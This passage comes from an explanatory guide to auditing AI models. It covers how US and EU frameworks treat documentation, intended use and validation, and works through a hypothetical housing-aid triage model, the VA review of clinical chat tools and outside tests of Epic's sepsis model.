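The guidance describes an inventory as common industry practice and explains why documentation helps, for example in tracking recommendations and exceptions. It does not list the documents a bank must hold or set a retention period. Under the guidance, internal auditors judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies. The auditor's clearest criterion is often the bank's own policy. If the policy requires a new validation every year and the last was eighteen months ago, the auditor has a clear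 finding, but if it requires one "as appropriate", the auditor has to argue that the risk justified a new validation.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults but not a chatbot that answers the same borrowers' questions. The regulators leave the choice of suitable controls for the chatbot to the bank's general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, states that they also planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request for information does not itself impose any duties.

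Both US documents leave out simple rule-based software. SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. An auditor should include such rules even when the framework does not, because a faulty rule can do as much harm as a faulty model.

### Voluntary schemes and what a certificate covers

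The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation understands and documents a system's intended purpose. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, and organisations can choose how much of it to follow unless a contract or law requires more.

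ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An organisation can hire a certifier to audit it against the standard. The organisation must be able to show, among other records, its risk assessments, its assessments of how its AI affects people, the results of internal audits, and a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has chosen and justifies any it has left out. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors.

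A certificate shows that the certifier found the management system acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how well any one model works. The supplier sets many of its own targets, so it could aim for 80% sensitivity and reach 85% while the model left hundreds of urgent applications unmarked. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, and certifiers usually examine only a sample of what it covers. If the supplier has 40 AI systems and the certifier picks five at random, the housing-aid model has a one-in-eight chance of being examined. The supplier may also retrain the model the week after the certifier leaves.

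The certificate is still useful because a supplier that routinely investigates complaints and corrects faults is more likely to notice a problem than one that doesn't. But the auditor should ask for the statement of applicability and the certifier's report, and then test the model separately.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives similar advice in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). It tells auditors to obtain any ISO 42001 report and check that it covers the places where the company trains and runs its models. It also tells them to confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and that the company has fixed problems found earlier.

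These guidelines are more specific about evidence than the NIST framework or SR 26-2. To check secure development, for example, the auditor obtains a list of every model the company developed or changed during the audit period and compares it with training logs and deployment records to find models missing from the list. The auditor then checks that each model in a sample was tested for attacks, privacy and bias before release. Because the guidelines focus heavily on security, an auditor of the housing-aid model would need other sources for questions about missed applications. The guidelines also often call for verifying that a test took place without defining an acceptable result.

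### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Who must follow it | Force | Main files | How long to keep them | Who outside can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and, with fewer duties, deployers | Law, with fines; main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity, logs | Ten years for documents; at least six months for logs | National authorities, and notified bodies where they take part; the public usually sees a database entry |
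| OMB M-25-21, high-impact AI | Federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | Binding within the executive branch; gives the public no rights | Test and risk plans, impact assessment, waivers, proof of the other practices | No period of its own; general federal records rules apply | OMB, GAO and inspectors general; the public sees most inventories and waiver summaries |
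| SR 26-2 | No one; it is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance only, but regulators can act on unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices | No mandatory list; inventory and documentation are good practice | No period of its own | Bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential |
| NIST framework | Anyone who chooses to | None, unless a contract or law adds it | No fixed list | The organisation decides | Anyone the organisation allows |
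| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | The certifier can refuse or withdraw the certificate | Risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, internal audit results | The organisation decides | The certifier; others usually see only the certificate |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Model providers that choose to | None, unless a contract adds it | Policies, model inventory, security tests, records of repairs | The organisation or its contracts decide | The auditor, and anyone else the provider allows |

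### Detailed lists or broad principles

Like a published list of audit questions, a detailed list of records such as Annex IV makes organisations easier to compare and gives them advance notice. The notice matters even more for records, because an organisation cannot recreate logs it did not keep.

But a supplier can fill in every heading without learning much about its model. It could sign and date the 92% test report that left out paper forms, and an authority that only checked for a signed report would accept it. Completing the lists also takes time and money. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

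The bank regulators make a reasonable case for principles. The same model can pose different risks at two banks, so a practice that works at one may be inappropriate at the other. A model that values a huge loan portfolio deserves more testing than one that predicts how much cash a branch will need. But if a bank and its auditor disagree about how much testing is enough, they won't find a definite answer in the guidance.

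The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems but gives no figure, and a single figure would make little sense for both a medical device and a hiring tool. It is more practical to standardise the requirements that suit almost any system, such as dates, version numbers, signatures, retention periods and access for auditors. Organisations can then choose their own tests and required results, as long as they record and justify them before seeing how the model performs.

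## What is the system for, and is it used that way?

An auditor has to establish what a system is for before asking whether it works, because a test result applies only to the kind of use the test imitated. The *intended use* is an organisation's statement of the task, users, affected people and setting for which it has approved a system, along with any exclusions. The statement should also explain how the output is used in a decision, since a wrong score does less harm if it only reorders a queue than if it settles a case.

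An adequate statement for the housing-aid model could read:

> The model marks applications for housing aid that need same-day handling. Intake caseworkers at the city housing office see the marks. The model covers every household that applies, online or on paper. Marked applications move to the urgent queue, and the rest keep their place in the ordinary queue. A caseworker can overrule the model whether or not it marked an application. Nobody may use the mark or the score to decide whether a household qualifies for aid or how much it receives.

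This is different from the office's goal of helping families before they lose their homes, which it could also pursue by hiring more caseworkers. Organisations often write down only the goal. For example, the first priority in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy (2025) is to give employees more access to useful, cost-effective AI tools. An auditor can check how many employees have access, but cannot tell from the priority whether a nurse may use a tool to summarise a patient's record.

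Intended use also differs from technical capability. The supplier may be able to show that the urgency score predicts which applications the office will reject, but the office has not approved that use. Actual use is distinct from both, and the auditor can learn what staff do with the score only from records made after release.

A system's stated purpose can be sensible even when its model predicts something else. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* summarises a study of a US health-care model meant to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers used health-care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and missed people who needed help. An auditor should therefore ask what quantity the model estimates, as well as what staff hope to learn from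 it.

### Where organisations state the use

Two of GAO's practices cover the basic documents. Under practice 1.1, the auditor collects strategic and implementation plans and checks whether they define what the system should achieve, who is responsible, how they will do it and by when. Under practice 1.7, the auditor asks what problem the system should solve, collects specifications, workflows and test plans, and compares them with the programme's goals. In the housing office, this comparison would have shown early that the test plan omits paper forms, which the statement of use covers.

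For high-impact AI in US federal agencies, the impact assessment is often the best single record of intended use. OMB requires the agency to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare it with the existing process. A claim that "urgent applicants wait one day instead of 21" is easier to check than a claim of "better service." The auditor should compare the date the assessment was signed with the date staff began using the system, because an assessment written afterwards could not have informed the decision. Even a timely assessment is mostly a forecast, so it is weak evidence of what happened later.

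*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. The auditor therefore needs the brochure as well as the manual. If the supplier limits the housing-aid model to ordering a queue in the manual but promises "fewer ineligible claims" in the brochure, it has described two different uses. The instructions for a high-risk system must also cover its accuracy, foreseeable misuse and the human oversight it needs, according to DATUREX's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*.

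White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse for not explaining whose intention counts or whether someone must state it in advance. The definition of intended purpose partly answers this by naming the provider and its documents. But it does not cover what the buyer wants from the system, so the housing office also needs its own statement of purpose.

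An inventory entry is shorter but useful for comparison. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 AI use cases in its 2025 inventory and classed 215 of them as high-impact, Air Force Times reported. Of the 367, 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and 72 were retired, according to MeriTalk. An auditor who finds staff using a system listed as retired or undeployed has a discrepancy to explain. But an inventory contains only what the organisation has declared, so a new use of an existing tool may never appear in it.

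The auditor should also read the contract for limits on use, and the training materials for what staff were taught to do. OMB requires periodic training specific to the system and how staff use it. A slide telling caseworkers to "clear the unmarked ones quickly" would be much more informative than an attendance list, which proves only that people were there.

### Comparing the statement with daily work

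The decisive test is to compare the approved statement, part by part, with records of what people do.

| Part of the statement | Records of actual use | Sign of a different use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Queue log, case files | Staff cite the mark when deciding something other than the order of work |
| Users | Access list, log-in history | Fraud investigators open the scores |
| People affected | Register of scored cases | The office scores tenants who never applied for aid |
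| Setting | Data exports, links to other systems | Another department receives the scores every week |
| Part in the decision | Times of marks, file openings and overrides | Caseworkers close unmarked applications without opening the documents |
| Exclusions | Reason codes, letters to applicants | A refusal letter gives low urgency as the reason |

Suppose the office approved 24 intake caseworkers as users, but the access list has 31 accounts. The other seven belong to the team that decides who qualifies for aid. The extra accounts are a weakness in access control, but they do not show that anyone misused the scores. According to the log, three of the seven never opened a score, and the other four opened scores almost every day.

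The auditor still doesn't know why, so the next step is to interview those four. The auditor should ask each of them to open the last application they refused and explain, screen by screen, how they reached the decision, because asking "Do you use the model only for its approved purpose?" invites a yes. The auditor should also ask whether anyone shares the scores outside the system, since a colleague who receives them in a spreadsheet will not appear in the access list or the log.

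### When a use grows

When an organisation extends its use of a system, the auditor has to ask again what the system is for and whether anyone has shown that it works. Under GAO's practice 4.5, the auditor looks for assessments that identify the conditions under which an organisation may expand a system. Experts at GAO's forum warned that a system that succeeds in one region may do badly in another because the people and circumstances differ.

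The Federal Reserve gives banks similar advice in SR 26-2. A sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it, so a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. OMB counts a significant change of context, scope or intended purpose as a "significant modification" if earlier evaluations, training or documents would now mislead people. A federal agency's impact assessment must include requirements for reassessing the system after such a change.

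An extension of a system's use is easiest to miss when staff start giving the output more weight. The supplier has not changed the code, so the model's version history does not record the change. To find it, an auditor has to check decisions and working instructions as well as technical change logs.

Not every change needs a full reassessment. If the housing office hires five more intake caseworkers to do the same job, it needs to train them and update the access list. But if it starts using the system to score emergency repair requests, it needs new tests, because urgent repairs may look nothing like urgent evictions.

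### Chat tools in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US veterans, offers its staff two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. A clinician enters information about a patient with a written instruction, called a *prompt*, and the tool returns text such as a draft visit note. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, published its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* on 11 June 2026.

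The inspectors started on 14 October 2025 and stopped for about three weeks during a government shutdown. They held their last interview on 2 February 2026 and finished their analysis three days later. They read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the technology office. On 15 January, they had already warned in a preliminary memorandum, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that clinicians could use the output to support medical decisions and copy it into health records.

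VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools for care. One of its two busy online discussion sites about AI had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that shows interest rather than clinical use. The best evidence came from an application in which staff shared prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. These prompts show that staff used the tools for clinical work and give examples of it, but staff chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share of all use could differ from the 59% found here.

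The department had not set out which clinical uses it allowed. Its AI teams offered optional tips on writing prompts. The inspectors cite guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT, but it was still a draft. One AI leader told them that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Yet the department also gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT for clinical documentation.

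VA classed a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and applied safeguards that included testing before deployment. The scribe, which VA was piloting, listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

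The review did not measure how often the tools made mistakes at VA or show that one had injured a patient. The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination (false content) rate of 1.5%. The study rated 44% of those errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. These results are a good reason to test VA's tools, but the rate at VA could be higher or lower. The patient-safety reporting system could not provide the missing VA data, since it had no category for AI.

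The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

- review current use, define the permissible clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and ways to reduce risk, and plan how to put these into practice
- evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to the chat tools
- oversee the addition of AI risks to existing patient-safety programmes, and ensure that staff can identify and report AI-related events

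The Under Secretary agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. In the reply, the Under Secretary promised guidance on staff use in clinical settings, technical controls to enforce it, performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, and penalties for inappropriate use. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General listed all three as open. Until VA completes the guidance, an auditor can record what clinicians do with the tools but has no official list of permitted uses to compare it with.

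### Whether a general tool can have an intended use

VA's leaders had a reasonable argument against narrow purpose statements. Much of a chat tool's value comes from tasks that nobody listed in advance, and officials could not approve every prompt from thousands of employees. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors acknowledged that this approach fit OMB's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but thought it overlooked how clinicians were using the tools.

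Lawyers make a related argument about the EU AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says that the idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits awkwardly with tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* sets out the case that a provider can leave a use possible without intending it, so most of the responsibility should move to the deployer. DLA Piper (2026) likewise argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose.

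The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a tool's intended purpose if the provider presents the tool as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but auditors can apply the same reasoning anywhere. For example, if a hospital tells staff that a chatbot is not for clinical work but trains them to write clinical notes with it, the hospital has not really excluded clinical work.

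An organisation can define the use of a general tool without predicting every prompt, by listing permitted and forbidden uses according to the task and the consequence of a mistake. A hospital's list might look like this:

| Task | If nobody notices a mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten an internal announcement | Colleagues misunderstand a date | All staff may do this |
| Draft a visit note from a transcript | A false statement stays in the patient's record | Allowed with a tested prompt, if the clinician checks the draft against the transcript |
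| Summarise a patient's history | A missing allergy leads to the wrong treatment | Allowed only where the hospital has tested for omissions |
| Choose a drug dose | The patient receives a harmful dose | Forbidden |

The hospital also needs a rule for unlisted tasks. It could allow them when they involve no patient information and nobody will base a decision about a person on the output. Grouping tasks this way is consistent with OMB's approach, which encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

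The inspectors' own work suggests this is practical. They sorted the 135 shared prompts by task and used Copilot Chat themselves to review inspection data such as interview transcripts and questionnaire responses. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the source material, and stated that AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported on the practice that September. The office was describing its own conduct, so an outside auditor would still want to see the prompts and the checks.

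Classifying uses by task has weaknesses. A clinician may ask for a summary and then rely on it to choose a treatment, which moves the use into a riskier row even though the prompt is the same. The hospital cannot enforce the list without a record of what staff ask the tool to do, and those records may contain sensitive patient information. Sampling a limited number of prompts under strict access rules is a workable compromise, although it will miss rare misuse.

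### When "not urgent" becomes a reason to refuse

The housing office approved its model only to order the queue. Suppose some members of the team that decides who qualifies for aid, under pressure to reduce the three-week wait, start to treat a missing mark as a reason to refuse an application. A family that can safely wait may still be entitled to aid. The supplier tested the model for urgency, so the 85% sensitivity figure does not measure how well it identifies families who do not qualify. Some of the 300 urgent applications that the model misses each year would now be refused instead of delayed.

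The auditor has already identified this team from the log. To estimate the effect on applicants, the auditor runs the model on applications from the year before its release. Staff had refused 20% of the applications that the model would have left unmarked. Since the release, they have refused 26% of unmarked applications. With about 48,300 unmarked applications a year, that is roughly 2,900 extra refusals annually.

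The rise could have another cause, such as stricter eligibility rules or a change in who applies. The auditor therefore reads a random sample of 200 refused applications without a mark. In 40 of them, the reason codes, caseworker notes and letters give no ground for refusal except low urgency. If the same share holds for all roughly 12,600 refusals, the practice affects about 2,500 households a year, give or take about 700.

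Interviews and team e-mails may show whether the practice began as a shortcut by a few caseworkers or on a manager's instruction. The office would need to correct different people in each case. Management might argue that the new use is worth keeping. It would then have to write a new statement of use and have someone test the model on eligibility decisions before staff continued.

In the EU, the change would also undermine the supplier's argument that the model is not high-risk because it only orders the queue. According to the European Commission's draft, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It is less clear whether an unofficial habit among staff counts as such a change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

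The housing office should stop the practice without waiting for that answer. It can remove the scores from the eligibility team's screens, use the refusal records to find the affected households, and reconsider their applications, starting with any that were urgent.

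## Was the system shown to work for that use?

*Validation* means showing, by tests and analysis, that a system does its intended task under the conditions of its use. A supplier can test its model thoroughly without validating it, if the tests covered a slightly different task, different people or an earlier version. "Was the model validated?" is therefore too broad a question, but an auditor can split it into five narrower ones and answer each from records.

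| Question | Records to request | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quantity the model estimates stand for the real aim? | Test plan dated before the results, with reasons for the choice of target | Compare the scores with a different measure of the aim |
| Do the test cases resemble the people and conditions of use? | Record of where the data came from, error analysis by group | Compare the test cases with the register of real ones |
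| Did the organisation release the version it tested? | Validation report with a version number and file fingerprint | Compute the fingerprint of the file in use |
| Who ran the tests, and could they object? | Testers' names and managers, log of objections | Follow several objections to see what changed |
| Does the result hold up when someone repeats it? | Test cases, settings and code | Run the test cases again |

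The date on the test plan matters because a supplier without a plan could try several measures and report the most flattering one.

GAO covers most of this in practices 3.3 to 3.8, which separate tests of each component from tests of the whole system. Testing components separately helps an auditor locate a fault. In the housing office, a scanning program turns paper forms into text before the model reads them, and the model marked only 10 of the 20 urgent paper applications. If the auditor types in the other 10 and the model then marks 8 of them, most of the fault lies in the scanning program, and retraining the model would not fix it.

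### Does the target stand for the aim?

A model's *target* is the quantity it learns to estimate. The Federal Reserve's guidance to banks, SR 26-2, treats the choice of target as part of a model's *conceptual soundness*. To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests. If a model is too complex for its theory to help much, the validator can compare it with other models or use techniques that show which inputs drive its scores. *Outcomes analysis*, another part of validation under SR 26-2, compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

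Outcomes analysis helps only if the validator picks the right outcome. The US health-care model that used spending to estimate need would have passed a test against spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients had lower spending because they had poorer access to care, not because they were healthier.

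The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with each patient's number of chronic conditions, a measure the model had not learned from. At the score where the care programme enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the percentage of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

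An auditor can run a similar check in the housing office, where the model learned from caseworkers' judgments of urgency. Suppose 60 households lost their homes within two weeks of applying, and caseworkers had judged only 45 of them urgent. A model that copied the caseworkers perfectly would score 100% in the supplier's test and still miss the other 15. This check is also incomplete, because the 60 don't include families who kept their homes thanks to prompt help.

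*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes how people can also misinterpret a score after a sound test. In its example, an employer's model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The test supports using the score to predict how long someone will stay, but not to judge their character.

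### Do the test cases resemble real ones?

To judge this, the auditor needs a *provenance record*, which documents where each piece of data came from and how it got into the test. The record should also explain how the developer separated training data from test data. If one family applied three times, its applications may be in both sets, and the model can then score well by recognising a case it was trained on. The auditor can search the data for such duplicates.

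Even a clean random split can give misleading results, because both parts come from the same place and period. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use clues about which hospital had taken the image. Testing on data from a later period or another site makes this sort of shortcut easier to catch.

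The mix of cases also affects how often the model's marks are right. The supplier's January test had 100 urgent applications among 1,000, and the model marked 92 of them. Suppose it also marked 9 of the 900 that were not urgent. Then 92 of its 101 marks were right, a *positive predictive value* of 91%. In an ordinary batch of 1,000 applications, only 40 are urgent. With the same error rates, the model would mark about 37 of them and about 10 others, and its positive predictive value would fall to 79%. Caseworkers would find a larger share of its marks mistaken than the test report led them to expect, even though the model is no worse.

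Averages can also hide poor performance for some groups, as the 85% sensitivity figure hid the model's poorer performance on paper forms. Under GAO's practice 3.8, the auditor checks whether the system performs differently for different populations. If older applicants are more likely to use paper, the model will make errors on their applications more often, even though age isn't one of its inputs.

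Officials who know that a test does not match the setting may not record the mismatch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials found that it did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier about ways to improve accuracy but kept no record of what they said. FEMA then continued with the supplier for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have relied on the system without knowing its limits. FEMA has since retired the system.

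### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented gap between a supplier's test results and those of an outside test involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The retrospective study used existing records from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

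The main result was an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure. An auditor should check what a percentage in a summary measures.

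*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the cut-off the researchers examined. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would raise alerts in about 190 stays, catching 23 cases and missing 47. Another review, *Transforming sepsis management*, gives a much higher alert burden, about 109 alerts per true case. The figures differ because the 12% counts each hospital stay once, while the 109 includes repeated alerts for the same patient.

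Epic's calculations may have been correct. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic had relied on billing codes. A billing code can show that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but is a poor guide to when a doctor could have acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order may give them little new information.

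The Michigan result came from one health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted from either extreme how the model would perform on its own wards.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. They ran the first version silently for comparison and set both versions' cut-offs to find 60% of cases.

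| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the outside results were close to Epic's. But most alerts were still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The cut-off needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed far more patients.

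An auditor should also check which patients these figures exclude. Epic advises against relying on scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The researchers report the exclusion, but a hospital that reads only the AUC would not know about it.

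The study may also have overstated the model's accuracy. Doctors were already seeing the alerts, which could have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Every site had tuned the model first, so the results do not cover an untuned copy. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

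### Versions, testers and repeat tests

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first. A hospital with the first version cannot rely on the second version's better results. Hospitals tune the second version on their own patients, so two hospitals that both run "version 2" may have different models.

An auditor can usually tell whether the tested file is the one in use by comparing *file fingerprints*. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The tester should record the fingerprint in the validation report so that the auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use.

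But the system includes more than the model file. The housing office could run the same model it tested and still miss more urgent cases because someone had raised the cut-off. The auditor should also compare the cut-off, the form fields and the scanning program with the report. If the model runs on the supplier's computers and the office cannot obtain the file, the auditor can ask for dated version records and rerun old test cases. Different scores would reveal a change, though identical scores on a few cases would not rule one out.

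The auditor also needs to know who did the testing. SR 26-2 uses the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on it. Suppose the supplier's tester wrote in February that the test left out paper forms, and the product manager replied "out of scope for now" and released the model. The tester found and reported the problem but lacked the standing to get it fixed.

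The auditor tests for effective challenge by picking several objections from the log and tracing what happened to each. If the log is empty after a dozen validations, the auditor should ask why. Testers can work for the company, since SR 26-2 puts the rigour of the review above its place in the organisation, but their bonuses should not depend on the release date.

Banks sometimes use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. SR 26-2 advises them to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as restricting its use. An auditor who finds that a model was released before its validation report was finished should look for the notice and any restrictions.

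For the repeat test, the auditor follows GAO's practice 3.3 by running test cases through the model and checking whether the results are accurate and reproducible. The practice also calls for records of *edge cases*, which are inputs at the extremes of the expected range. For the housing-aid model, these might include a household of twelve or an eviction date that has already passed. Under practice 3.7, the auditor asks whether users and affected people can test the system themselves. A tenants' advice centre may know of awkward cases that engineers might not think of.

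### When the supplier withholds code and data

Suppliers often treat their code and training data as trade secrets. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may not receive them, but still expects sound practice to include understanding the model's design, development data and performance. The housing office can ask its supplier for answers that do not require the code:

- What did the supplier train the model to predict, and who judged the correct answers?
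- Which places and dates did the training and test data come from, and which cases did the supplier leave out?
- Which version do the results describe, and how will the supplier announce a new one?
- How do the error rates differ between groups of applicants?
- May the office test the model itself and share the results?

The last answer matters most, because a buyer can learn a good deal from inputs and outputs alone. GAO reports that OMB's guidance on buying AI advises federal agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract. For independent evaluations, agencies should choose data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data in actual use.

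The housing office could follow the same advice with 1,000 recent applications, including paper ones. Two caseworkers would judge each application separately, and a third would settle disagreements. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier will see the applications, but the office can withhold the caseworkers' answers. The office should use new cases for the next test, because the supplier may have tuned the model on the old ones.

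A test like this shows how often the model is wrong but may not explain why. Without the training data, the office also can't rule out that the model was trained on some of the applications. The office can avoid this problem by using applications that arrived after the model's release date.

A buyer can lose the chance to test a system by signing a contract that doesn't let them require it. FEMA officials bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. The terms did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award. If a supplier refuses both to answer questions and to allow a test, the auditor should report that the office has no adequate evidence that the model works, which is a serious finding but does not show that the model fails.

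### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that organisations gather such evidence in a *validity case*, a reasoned argument for each claim they use to make decisions about people. A validity case consists of seven questions, which this table applies to the housing-aid model.

| Question | Evidence for the housing-aid model |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | A definition of "needs same-day handling" and of what the mark may influence |
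| Do the observations support that meaning? | How caseworkers judged urgency, and how their judgments compare with later evictions |
| What could undermine the inference? | A test of whether the model relies on something incidental, such as the length of the application |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Results for paper forms, ordinary months and the office's own applicants |
| What reliance is justified? | A comparison with sorting by hand, and a rule that marks only order the queue |
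| Who must answer a challenge? | A named reviewer who can examine the evidence and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | A list of changes that require new validation, and the name of someone who can suspend use |

The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. A large, representative test doesn't help if "urgent" has no clear meaning. For the same reason, the paper warns against averaging the answers into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious gap on another.

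An assessor can reach four conclusions. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the organisation must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but there is too little evidence, the organisation must gather more, narrow the use or delay it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the organisation must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. Under the third conclusion, the housing office could keep the model for online applications and have staff sort paper ones by hand.

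Judging whether to rely on a system requires comparing it with realistic alternatives, which ordinary accuracy tests often don't do. GAO describes a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs acquired to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses. The department retired it in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

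A validity case requires more judgment than a checklist does, and two assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their proposal leads to consistent findings or better decisions. They also accept that human procedures need the same scrutiny. This is fair, because the housing office may never have measured how many urgent applications its caseworkers miss on their own.

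### Agents and open-ended tasks

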